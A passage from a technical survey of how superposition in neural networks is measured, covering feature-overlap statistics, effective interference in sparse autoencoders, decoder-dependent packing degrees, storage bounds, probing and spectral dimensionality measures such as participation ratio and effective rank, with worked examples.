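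If at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, coherence guarantees that the interference can't exceed kμ. Since μ is at least about 1/√m when n is large, this guarantee is useless beyond roughly √m active features, or 28 in 768 dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same gap between guaranteed and typical performance when they studied whether a ReLU readout can identify exactly which features are active. With well-spread directions, the readout correctly identifies every set of up to about √m active features, and most random sets of up to about m/log n.

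### Overlap relative to the best possible

The achievable overlap depends on n and m, so raw averages are hard to compare between layers. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) therefore rescale the average in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, which studies networks that process graphs (sets of nodes joined by links). They estimate a direction for each concept from either a trained linear readout or the average activation of a class, and keep only the n concepts that the network reliably distinguishes.

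They first estimate how many dimensions the directions really use. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix of directions and pᵢ is σᵢ divided by their sum, the effective rank is

EffRank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

It equals r if r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The superposition index is then the number of features per effective dimension:

SI = n / EffRank

For the second statistic, Pertl and colleagues round the effective rank up to a whole number r, project the directions onto their r main dimensions and rescale them to length one. If c is the average squared cosine over all pairs, the Welch-normalised overlap is

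WNO = (c − c_min) / (1/r − c_min), where c_min = max(0, (n − r)/(r(n − 1)))

c_min is the smallest achievable average, and 1/r is the expected value for random directions. WNO is therefore 0 for the best possible packing, 1 for a random one, and above 1 for one worse than random. Rotating the directions changes neither statistic.

The two ways of fitting four features into three dimensions show how the scale works. The tetrahedron has an SI of 4/3 and a WNO of 0. In the other arrangement, two opposite features share one dimension and the remaining two have a dimension each. Its singular values are √2, 1 and 1, so its effective rank is 2.96 and its SI is 1.35. Its average squared cosine is 2/12, a quarter of the way from the minimum of 1/9 to the random value of 1/3, so its WNO is 0.25.

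Pertl and colleagues introduced WNO because SI doesn't consider the angles between features. But for unit directions, the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values is n + T, so WNO also depends only on the singular values, unless the projection changes this. Arrangements with the same singular values therefore have the same WNO. The first three sets in the table above, including the one with duplicated directions, all have an SI of 2 and a WNO of 0.

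A related problem is that their illustration gives an effective rank of about 2 both to six vectors arranged as a hexagon in a plane and to six arranged as two opposite clusters. But two tight opposite clusters lie almost along a single line, so their effective rank is close to 1.

Both statistics can indicate superposition even when a layer has no more features than dimensions. In some of their networks, four concepts in a layer of 16 dimensions had an SI above 1 and overlapped more than random directions would. This shows how the network arranges those features, but it is superposition in the sense of n > m only if the layer also holds many features that nobody looked for.

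### Potential and realised interference

All the statistics so far describe potential interference, because they use only the feature directions. The actual interference in a network also depends on which features are active and how the network reads them.

Elhage and colleagues worked this out for inputs with a single active feature. If feature i has value 1 and every other feature is off, the error on the other features' readouts in the toy model is

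Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where Iⱼ is the importance of feature j and bⱼ its offset. Without the ReLU and the offsets, the sum would be Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)², an importance-weighted version of squared overlap. With them, a negative overlap costs nothing, and neither does a positive one that is smaller than the size of a negative offset.

An opposite pair has an overlap of −1, the largest magnitude possible between unit vectors, yet it causes no error on single-feature inputs because the ReLU removes negative overlaps. In the pentagon, each feature's squared overlaps sum to 1.5. The ReLU removes the 1.31 that comes from negative overlaps and leaves 0.19. An offset of −0.31 would remove the rest, but the active feature would then read 0.69 instead of 1 unless the model lengthened its vectors. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* uses the term "harmful interference" only for positive overlaps,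 since only these can switch on the readout of an absent feature.

Even for a linear readout, squared overlap can overstate the damage from interference. For uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1, Shi and colleagues show that reading each feature along its own unit direction gives a total expected squared error of T, or 7.5 for the pentagon. Predicting zero for all five features would give a smaller error of 5. The best linear readout has an error of n − m = 3. For a tight frame, it uses the same directions but multiplies every readout by m/n, which is 0.4 for the pentagon. This scaling introduces an error of 0.36 into each feature's own signal, 1.8 in total, but reduces the error from interference from 7.5 to 1.2.

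### Weighting overlaps by activity

Measuring realised interference means weighting each overlap by how the features behave on real inputs. For a plain linear readout and uncorrelated features, the formula of Shi and colleagues gives the expected squared interference on feature i as

Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² Var(xⱼ)

for unit directions and features of mean 0. An overlap with a feature that is almost always off therefore contributes little. If the features are correlated, the calculation needs their full covariance matrix, because their contributions can then reinforce or cancel one another.

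Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define a different weighting for sparse autoencoders. If latents i and j have unit directions dᵢ and dⱼ and activations zᵢ and zⱼ, their effective interference is

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ) E[zᵢzⱼ] = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the overlap of the two directions, πᵢⱼ is how often both latents are active and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their activations when they are. (Iᵢⱼ is unrelated to the importance Iⱼ above.) For an opposite pair of on-off features, each active 5% of the time and independently, it is −1 × 0.0025 × 1 = −0.0025. If the two are never active together, it is zero.

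Effective interference also avoids feature dimensionality's dependence on how features are scaled. Doubling a direction's length and halving its activations leaves dᵢzᵢ, and so Iᵢⱼ, unchanged. Iᵢⱼ is proportional to the plain overlap only if E[zᵢzⱼ] is the same for every pair, which Costa and Tolooshams describe as the hidden assumption behind purely geometric measures.

They tested the difference on four types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, trained on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M. During training, the squared overlap between directions rose, while squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Someone tracking only the cosines would have concluded that interference was getting worse. Their analysis suggests that training pushes apart the directions of latents that are often active together and lets other pairs overlap.

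The remaining interference was substantial. The average squared length of the SAE's reconstruction is the sum of each latent's individual contribution plus twice the effective interference of each pair. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder directions, the usual design, the absolute values of the pair terms added up to 40–50% of that total. Many positive and negative terms cancelled, so their net contribution was only about 15–25%. Averaging signed overlaps can hide strong interactions in the same way.

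However, effective interference counts a pair only when both latents are active, so it misses interference with inactive features, which is mostly what concerned Elhage and colleagues. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.5 and never occur together. Their effective interference is zero, but whenever one has value 1, the plain readout of the other is 0.5, and the network needs a threshold to suppress it. The variance-weighted sum above includes this error. Costa and Tolooshams caution that the sign of Iᵢⱼ doesn't show whether an interaction helps or harms the reconstruction. The statistic also depends on the SAE, so it changes if the SAE splits one feature into several latents.

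### When overlap improves the readout

Two features that always have the same value can share one dimension perfectly. If both have the direction 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, then h = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂. The readout of the first feature is 0.71h = ½x₁ + ½x₂, which equals x₁ whenever x₂ = x₁, with half of the value coming from interference. If the first feature appears alone with value 1, both readouts are ½. The coherence is 1 both for this pair, whose cosine is +1, and for an opposite pair, whose cosine is −1, even though a shared direction suits features that always occur together and opposite directions suit features that rarely do.

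Prieto and colleagues show that this generalises. If the values of all n features vary within only m dimensions, a linear model can reconstruct every feature exactly, and the interference on feature i is (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, a fixed fraction of the correct signal. Real data meet this condition only approximately, so some harmful interference remains for a ReLU and a negative offset to remove.

They measured the effect in their model of word occurrences in Wikipedia by reconstructing a word in isolation and then in its real context. For 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the model reconstructed that word better in context than alone, which would not happen if overlap only did damage. The model also explained over half of the variance of the band members' surnames in real passages, but almost none when it saw each surname alone. Related words supplied evidence that was missing when a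 word appeared alone, and the offset kept them from triggering "Beatles" when that word was absent. The directions for the twelve months also all overlapped, yet a linear readout explained 98% of their variance.

Prieto and colleagues also measured total overlap restricted to a group of related words, taking the square root of T without rescaling the vectors. As they widened the layer, this measure fell towards zero for the months, but the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped. An average over all 10,000 words would have hidden this difference.

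The toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which had far simpler correlations, tended to represent features that occur together in orthogonal directions, and used similar directions only when there wasn't enough room. With two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, where the members of a set always occur together, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal to one another. If they were exactly orthogonal and all vectors had length one, T would be 20, all of it from pairs in different sets. The active features would not interfere with one another on inputs that activate just one of the sets.

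## How many features can be read back: counts that depend on the decoder

Overlap statistics describe the feature directions, but they don't settle how many features a later layer could use. Prieto and colleagues therefore make recovery part of the definition of superposition. A decoder, in their sense, is any function that takes the activation vector h = Wx and returns an estimate x̂ᵢ of every feature. Its score on feature i is the share of that feature's variance that it explains:

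R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²] / Var(xᵢ)

A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always returns the feature's average scores 0. For a chosen tolerance ε, a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- Overlap: every feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
- Recovery: a single decoder reaches R² ≥ 1 − ε on every feature in the set.

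A feature in such a set is in linear superposition if some linear decoder (a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant) reaches the required score, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder does. The twelve months in the word-occurrence model are in linear superposition because a linear readout recovered them despite their overlaps.

### The packing degree

Shi and colleagues turn the definition into a count. For a tolerance ε and a class of permitted decoders Ψ, the packing degree is the size of the largest set F that meets both conditions, divided by the width:

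κ_ε(W; Ψ) = (1/m) max |F|

The earlier example of two on/off features in one dimension shows how much this number depends on Ψ and ε. The directions are +1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. Each feature is on independently with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p).

The covariance of h with x₁ is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p). Their squared correlation is therefore ½, and the best linear decoder explains half of each feature's variance however rare the features are. The decoder that returns ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) has an expected squared error of p² on each feature, so

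R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.05 this is about 0.947. The packing degrees for one unchanged pair of weights are then:

| Decoder | How often each feature is on | R² | κ at ε = 0.5 | κ at ε = 0.1 | κ at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear | Any frequency | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | 30% | 0.571 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | 5% | 0.947 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU | 0.5% | 0.995 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

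A better decoder would not change the count of zero at 5%. The layer's state is h = 0 both when neither feature is on and when both are, and the best possible guess in that state raises R² only from 0.9474 to 0.9475. A packing degree is incomplete unless it is reported with its decoder class, tolerance and input distribution.

Allowing every possible decoder doesn't remove the dependence, because it makes the count far too high. Suppose ten on/off features have the directions 1, 2, 4, …, 512 in a single dimension. The activation h is then a whole number whose binary digits are the ten feature values, and a decoder that reads the digits recovers all of them exactly. The packing degree is 10 at any tolerance, but noise of size 1 in h would make the decoder return wrong values. With unlimited numerical precision, the width doesn't limit this count.

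Linear decoders have the opposite problem when the features are uncorrelated, because the shares of variance that the best linear readouts explain add up to at most m, as the capacity argument showed. At most m/(1 − ε) features can therefore reach a score of 1 − ε, so the linear packing degree can't exceed 1/(1 − ε), or 1.11 at a tolerance of 0.1. Correlated features can exceed this limit, sometimes trivially. For example, if a layer's only dimension encodes temperature and the list of features includes both "degrees Celsius" and "degrees Fahrenheit", a linear decoder can read both perfectly, and the packing degree is 2.

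The overlap condition also causes two problems. First, it can exclude features that the decoder can read. In a layer with 30 dimensions, suppose 29 features have a dimension each and two rare features share the last one as an opposite pair. A ReLU decoder can read all 31 features, but the 29 are orthogonal to everything else, so they can't belong to F, and the packing degree is 2/30. Second, stretching the activation space can change the result. In the earlier example of two orthogonal features, doubling one neuron makes their directions overlap, so the packing degree jumps from 0 to 1 although the network computes the same function. Counting every feature that the decoder can read, whether or not it overlaps with others, avoids both problems, and if that count exceeds m, some of the directions must overlap anyway.

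Prieto and colleagues counted readable words in an 800-dimensional version of the word-occurrence model. With a threshold of 0.5, they found 522 words in linear superposition, all among the most frequent, and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. That is 5.7 readable words per dimension in total, but only 0.65 for a linear decoder. A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, and a stricter one would lower both figures. The counts also depend on the choice of inputs, since the Beatles' surnames pass this threshold only in context.

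Words that were recovered poorly, with an R² below 0.3, still formed clusters by topic. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the model placing them along directions shared with related words. A count of readable features leaves these words out, even though their directions suggest that the model represents them.

### Does sharing improve reconstruction?

Shi and colleagues add a second measure, the superposition benefit, which compares the layer with the best layer of the same width that has no overlaps. Let R*(W) be the lowest total squared error that any decoder in Ψ achieves with the encoder W. Then

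S(W) = min R*(W′) − R*(W)

where the minimum runs over all encoders W′ whose feature directions are mutually orthogonal. (Strictly, it is an infimum, as is R* itself.) Such an encoder can represent at most m features and has to drop the others.

In the two-feature example at p = 0.05, the best orthogonal encoder stores only one feature. The decoder outputs the average for the other, which gives an error of p(1 − p) = 0.0475. Storing both features in opposite directions and using the best unrestricted decoder gives an error of 0.0050, so the benefit is 0.0425. With linear decoders, the opposite pair has an error of ½ × 0.0475 per feature, or 0.0475 in total, so the benefit is exactly zero.

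When n uncorrelated features of variance 1 are stored in m dimensions, no linear decoder has a total squared error below n − m, and dropping n − m features achieves that. If features are correlated, combining them can give a lower error than dropping some, even with a linear decoder. For example, suppose two features of variance 1 have a correlation of ½ and must share one dimension. Storing one and predicting the other from it leaves an error of 1 − ¼ = 0.75, while storing their sum leaves 0.5, a benefit of 0.25.

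The benefit measures something different from the packing degree, since a layer may hold many readable features and still do worse overall than one that concentrates on a few. The benefit also depends more on the choice of units. Halving a feature's unit of measurement doubles its values and quadruples its squared error but leaves R² unchanged.

### Ceilings on storage

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study how many features a layer of width m could hold if someone designed its weights for the purpose. They separate two claims that researchers often merge: that activations are a weighted sum of feature directions, and that a linear readout can recover the features from the activations. They ask what width allows one fixed linear map to recover every feature to within ε, on every input with at most k active features whose values lie between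 −1 and 1.

A width of order k² log n / ε² is enough to represent n features when k are active at once. Random directions in a space of that width overlap by less than ε/k, so the total interference from k active features is at most ε. Because the required width grows logarithmically with n, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width, as long as few are active together.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no design does much better, even if the readout directions differ from the feature directions. The width m must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). If bᵢ is the readout direction of feature i, the table of dot products bᵢ·wⱼ must have diagonal entries close to 1 and rank at most m. Such a table can't have tiny entries everywhere else unless m is large. If m is too small, some readout has products larger than ε/k in size with at least 2k other features. At least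 k of these products have the same sign, and an input that activates exactly k features with same-sign products pushes the readout's error above ε.

A bound of the same form applies to decoders that only have to detect whether each on/off feature is on, using a threshold. Adding a bias and a ReLU therefore doesn't change the nearly quadratic growth. A ReLU had a large advantage in the two-feature example, but the score there was an average over inputs, and here the decoder must succeed on every permitted input.

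Sparse optimisation needs much less width. For each input, this kind of decoder finds the feature vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed h. If the encoder keeps different sparse inputs well apart, as suitable random directions do, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover every input with k active features exactly. This is a classical result in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

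| Decoder | What must succeed | Width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map, with or without a threshold | Every input with up to k active features | k² log n is enough; (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary |
| One linear map, random directions | Any given set of k active features, with high probability | k log n is enough |
| Sparse optimisation | Every input with up to k active features, exactly | k log(n/k) is enough |

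The middle row comes from *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026). The paper shows that the quadratic scaling arises from requiring success for every combination, including the few in which all the interference has the same sign. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same gap for ReLU readouts.

The unknown constants in these formulas matter a great deal. For a million features with 100 active at once, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives widths of about 920 for sparse optimisation and 20,000 for linear recovery, and notes that a typical transformer width of 4,096 lies between them. Both figures assume that these constants equal 1. The linear figure also falls outside the range of the theorem for real-valued features, which would require ε above 2.2 here.

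The numbers are different where the proofs supply constants. With ε = ½, the construction by Garg and colleagues takes over two million dimensions, more than giving each feature its own dimension would. At the same ε and without noise, Vompa's condition, m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ), gives about 15,300 dimensions for a failure probability δ of 1%. Success is certain or likely at these widths, but smaller ones may also work.

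A linear map can support exponentially many features even though the linear packing degree of uncorrelated features can't exceed 1/(1 − ε), because the two results use different measures of error. A feature that is on for one input in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001. A readout with a typical error of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, a hundred times that variance, so its R² is around −99. Yet thresholding the readout at ½ would nearly always identify correctly whether the feature is on.

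If W is known, one can also compute how many features can be active at once in a particular layer and still be read correctly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for on/off features and a ReLU readout with suitable offsets. The test adds each feature's k largest positive overlaps to the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative ones. The readout identifies every set of up to k active features correctly if, for every feature, this total is below the squared length of its vector. In the triangle, whose overlaps are all −½, the total is ½ for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3, so any two features may be on together. The pentagon has more features per dimension, but its total for k = 2 is already 0.62 + 0.81 = 1.43, so the readout is guaranteed to be correct only with one active feature at a time.

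These ceilings describe weights chosen for storage. Training may find a much less crowded arrangement, as it does in the toy model on dense inputs, so the ceilings don't measure what a trained network does. Calculating them also requires k, which nobody knows for a language model.

It isn't clear which upper bound is relevant. Each ordinary neuron in the next layer applies one linear readout and one nonlinearity, which favours the linear bounds. Vompa points out that transformers can in principle do iterative sparse decoding, so they could use features that a single linear readout can't recover. But a proof that suitable weights exist is not evidence that training finds them.

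### Counting readable features in a trained network

To count the readable features in a real layer, a researcher needs a list of candidate features, their values on a sample of inputs, and a probe for each feature. A probe is a small model trained to predict a feature from the layer's activations. Together, the probes can serve as the single decoder in the definition, each supplying one output. For a layer of width 4,096, a packing degree above 1 requires at least 4,097 labelled features that all pass the threshold. The count misses any readable feature not on the list, so in practice the method can establish little more than a lower bound for a given list.

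Poor accuracy from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent. In the Othello network described earlier, a linear probe did far worse on black and white than on "mine" and "theirs". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured the network again and found that a nonlinear probe raised accuracy on the colour labels from 74.5% to 89.2%, but did no better than a linear one on the "mine" and "theirs" labels. A black piece is "mine" when black is to move and "theirs" when white is. The network therefore contains the colour information, but as a combination of ownership and turn that no fixed weighted sum of the two can reproduce.

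Anyone who had tried only the colour labels would have concluded from the 74.5% accuracy that the features were absent. In the original study of this network, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), nonlinear probes had an error rate of about 26% on a randomised network, so probes can reach a similar accuracy even when the network is untrained. This control is essential because a probe's raw accuracy includes whatever one can guess from the inputs and the base rates.

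A nonlinear probe can read colour, but it may be computing colour from ownership and turn rather than finding it stored, so it is unclear whether colour should count as a further feature of the network. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a positive result from an arbitrarily powerful probe can come from the probe's own abilities. Using only linear probes limits this risk, but the count then misses nonlinear superposition, which accounted for most of the readable words in the word-occurrence model.

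A linear probe for one feature may also succeed by tracking another feature that always occurs with it in the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations by withholding certain combinations of features during training. With up to 500 features, linear probes were 83% accurate on the unseen combinations, and sparse optimisation with directions learned from the data was 92% accurate. With the true directions, sparse optimisation reached about 97%, even with 10,000 features, so the features were recoverable where linear probes failed.

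In a real network, however, the true directions are unknown and hard to learn. At 10,000 features, the values recovered with learned directions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true values. A low count from such a decoder, or from a sparse autoencoder, may therefore reflect poor estimates of the directions rather than a layer with few features.

A high count is also ambiguous, because a feature can be readable without the network using it. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random one-layer networks make the AND of every pair of on/off inputs linearly readable. With 1,000 inputs, a probe could read 499,500 of these ANDs from a network that has never been trained. Trained networks can also contain readable features that they don't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the board state was linearly readable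 in a one-layer Othello model, but that the model's choice of moves did not causally depend on it, whereas a four-layer model's choice did.

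## Participation ratio and effective rank: counts from the activation spectrum

Counting the dimensions along which a layer's activations vary is much easier than counting readable features, because it requires only the activations. The usual method divides the total variance into shares, one per direction, and calculates how many equal shares would be as spread out as the actual ones.

### Effective numbers

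Ecologists have the same problem when a few species dominate a habitat. They report the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the real mixture. For shares p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1, the Hill family of effective numbers is

D_q = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

where a higher order q gives more weight to large shares. At q = 0, D_q is the number of nonzero shares. At q = 1 the exponent is undefined, but D_q approaches exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy. At q = 2 it is the participation ratio, 1/Σᵢ pᵢ². For shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1:

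| Order q | Calculation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 4 |
| 1 | exp(0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 2.303) | 2.56 |
| 2 | 1/(0.49 + 0.03) | 1.92 |

Four equal shares would give an effective number of 4 at every order q. When the shares are unequal, the effective number falls as q rises. Guo and colleagues count represented features using the order-2 effective number for the squared lengths of the feature directions.

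### From activations to a spectrum

To apply these numbers to a layer, one records its activation vectors on many inputs, subtracts their average and computes the m × m covariance matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are uncorrelated directions of variation, and its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₘ, the spectrum, are the variances along them. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives the shares, and the participation ratio becomes

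PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Del Giudice's (2020) tutorial explains indices such as the participation ratio and effective rank as the number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the original variables. Unlike the rank, which counts every nonzero eigenvalue, the participation ratio barely changes when a tiny eigenvalue is added.

Effective rank comes from signal processing. In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli wanted a version of rank that an optimiser could reduce gradually, which is impossible with ordinary rank because it is always a whole number. Their definition divides a matrix's singular values by their sum, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting values. The superposition index for graph networks uses the same definition.

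Effective rank depends on which matrix it is computed from. The singular values of the covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, but those of the centred activation matrix are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. Roy and Vetterli define effective rank for any nonzero matrix, and their opening example is a covariance matrix. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, use the activation matrix, while *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) uses the covariance eigenvalues. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses the name "effective rank" for the participation ratio.

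For variance shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, these three versions of "effective rank" are 3.58 from the activation matrix, 2.56 from the covariance matrix and 1.92 from the participation ratio. The values always decrease in this order unless all nonzero eigenvalues are equal, and they can differ widely. In a 1,000-dimensional layer where one direction has 1,000 times the variance of each of the others, they are 927, 63 and 4. A reported effective rank is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version it used.

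### Estimating the spectrum from samples

Small samples make the participation ratio too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation for this bias. When all of a layer's neurons are available, as they are in an artificial network, it reduces to

1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/P + 1/PR(true)

where P is the number of inputs. It assumes activation vectors of similar lengths. With a true value of 200, a sample of 100 inputs gives about 67, and 10,000 inputs give about 196.

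The bias arises because the sums in the formula include products in which the same input appears more than once. Chun and colleagues remove most of it by averaging only over products of different inputs. They tested the correction on a version of Meta's language model Llama 3 with a width of 4,096, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low, but it still showed the same overall pattern, rising towards the middle layers and then falling. Comparisons between layers may therefore be reliable with a small sample even when the absolute values are not, provided that every layer has the same inputs.

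Both counts also depend on whether the average activation is subtracted first. Suppose the activations have variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions and an average vector of length 30. With the average subtracted, the participation ratio is 100. Without subtracting it, the direction of the average has an eigenvalue of 901 and the other 99 have eigenvalues of 1, so the ratio is 1.23. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses both counts to measure the variety of language models' answers, also found that the average direction dominated the uncentred spectrum.

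### Why these counts can't detect superposition

A layer of width m has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and no Hill number exceeds the number of nonzero shares, so neither the participation ratio nor the effective rank can exceed m.

Suppose a layer represents five independent features of variance 1, whose directions form a regular pentagon in a plane. The covariance matrix WWᵀ equals 5/2 times the identity matrix because the pentagon is a tight frame. Both eigenvalues are therefore 2.5, each has a share of ½, and the effective number is 2 at every order. A layer with two such features in orthogonal directions has two eigenvalues of 1, so its effective number is also 2, even though it has one feature per dimension and the pentagon layer has 2.5.

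Variances and correlations alone can't show that a network uses superposition, so replacing the participation ratio or effective rank with another function of the eigenvalues wouldn't help. Any covariance matrix could have come from m or fewer uncorrelated features with orthogonal directions, since its own eigenvectors give such a set of directions.

Evidence for superposition has to come from properties of the activations other than their covariance. If the pentagon's features are rare and never negative, most nonzero activation vectors lie along five rays from the origin, whereas two orthogonal features would produce two rays. This difference does not appear in the covariance matrix, but a sparse autoencoder can use it.

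In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether there is a statistical test for superposition. Shi and colleagues think this question has been reformulated but not answered, because any verdict depends on the list of features, the tolerance and the permitted decoders.

### Eigenvalues of sparse autoencoder codes

An SAE has more latents than the layer has dimensions, so one could instead compute the spectrum of the latents' activations, or codes. Bereska and colleagues argue that this can't work because the covariance matrix of the codes still has rank at most m, so its eigenvalues can't reveal more than m features, however large the SAE is.

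The argument is correct for any linear function of the activations. If the activations h have covariance matrix Σ, then u = Ah + b has covariance matrix AΣAᵀ, whose rank can't exceed that of Σ. But the SAE that Bereska and colleagues use applies a ReLU to u, and a ReLU can raise the rank.

One dimension is enough to show this. Let h take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let the two latents be z₁ = ReLU(h) and z₂ = ReLU(−h). The codes are (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). Each latent has variance 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, and their covariance is 0 − 1/9 = −1/9:

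| | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2/9 | −1/9 |
| z₂ | −1/9 | 2/9 |

The eigenvalues are 1/3 and 1/9, so the rank is 2 although m = 1, and the participation ratio is 1.6. (If h were never 0, the two latents would always sum to 1 and the rank would be 1.)

A ReLU can raise the rank of a matrix, and work on matrix compression uses this effect in reverse. *An extrapolated and provably convergent algorithm for nonlinear matrix decomposition* (2025) describes replacing the zeros of a sparse matrix with negative numbers to lower its rank, so that a ReLU restores the original. *A Momentum Accelerated Algorithm for ReLU-based Nonlinear Matrix Decomposition* (2024) gives an example in which a ReLU turns a matrix of rank 2 into one of rank 5.

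A spectral count of the codes could therefore exceed m. It could also correct for some redundant latents, because latents that always fire together in fixed proportions do not add to it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many SAEs can perfectly reconstruct activations that vary along a single direction. One has two latents, one for each sign, as in the example above. Another has four, two for each sign, and the two in each pair are always equally active. In both cases the codes have rank 2 and, for the values −1, 0 and 1, a participation ratio of 1.6.

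Latents that are never active together still add to the participation ratio of an SAE's codes, so a value far above m can come from an SAE dividing one feature into many narrow pieces. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle, which one could regard as a single two-dimensional feature. An SAE with 100 evenly spaced latents, of which only the best match is active at a time, reconstructs every point to within about 3% of the radius, and its codes have a participation ratio of about 99. Even in the one-dimensional example, the two latents could be separate features or the two signs of one property, such as warmer and colder than average.

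Nobody appears to have used this count to measure superposition. Bereska and colleagues gave up their attempt, which looked for latents that always occur together, because of the supposed rank limit. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) computed the effective rank of ZᵀZ, where Z is the matrix of codes, for SAEs trained on image models, but used it to measure how varied the combinations of active latents were.

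As the SAEs used more latents per input, the effective rank soon levelled off for standard designs. It kept growing for a design that chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. The image model's activations were the same throughout, so the count depended heavily on the SAE. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also uses effective rank as an SAE metric and interprets it as a measure of diversity.

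The rank limit still applies to the latents' directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) computes the effective rank of groups of these directions and divides it by the layer's width, 768. The directions are vectors in the activation space, so this ratio can't exceed 1.

### Unused width and uneven variance

Spectral counts can show how much of a layer's width the activations use, though not how many features the layer represents. Wang and colleagues measured this in several families of language models, using 10 million vectors for each type of activation. The outputs of attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, had an effective rank of about 60% of the width. The figure was around 90% for the outputs of the feed-forward layers and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

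When the effective rank is 60% of the dimensions, the other 40% can still carry some variance. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 75% of the attention output's singular values exceeded 1% of the largest one. A more direct test was to keep only the dimensions with the most variance and measure how well the model still predicted text. Keeping 39% of the attention output's dimensions recovered over 99% of the performance lost by removing the whole output. Reaching the same level took 95% of the dimensions for the feed-forward output and 97% for the residual stream.

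This affects superposition estimates that divide the number of features by the width. Suppose an attention output and a residual stream each represent 10,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. Both have about 2.4 features per dimension, but if their effective ranks are 60% and 90% of the width, they have about 4.1 and 2.7 features per effective dimension. A layer with fewer features than neurons might still have to overlap those features if its activations used only a small part of the space.

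Dividing the number of features by the effective dimension can overstate superposition, because the effective dimension also falls when features merely differ in variance. Two independent features with orthogonal directions and variances of 9 and 1 have a participation ratio of 100/82 = 1.22. Dividing 2 by 1.22 gives 1.64 features per effective dimension, even though the directions don't overlap. Pertl and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their superposition index by using the spectrum of the feature directions instead of the activations. That spectrum doesn't depend on the features' variances when the directions have length one.

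Low effective rank also makes SAEs harder to train. Wang and colleagues found that SAEs trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead latents, which never activate on 10 million tokens. In SAEs with a million latents, they reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% by initialising the latents' directions in the subspace with the most variance and changing the optimiser. An SAE-based comparison between an attention output and a residual stream could therefore partly reflect how many latents died in training.

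The participation ratio also measures anisotropy, the degree to which some directions vary more than others. If r eigenvalues are nonzero, with average a and variance s², then

PR = r / (1 + s²/a²)

A value close to the width means the variance is nearly equal in every direction. A low value may mean that the layer uses few dimensions, or only that one direction has extreme variance, as in the layer with 1,000 dimensions and a participation ratio of 4. Wang and colleagues excluded vectors with unusually large norms because rare outliers can inflate the variance along a few directions.

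### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position locally within the data. A circle in a plane has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single angle specifies each point, but its participation ratio is 2.

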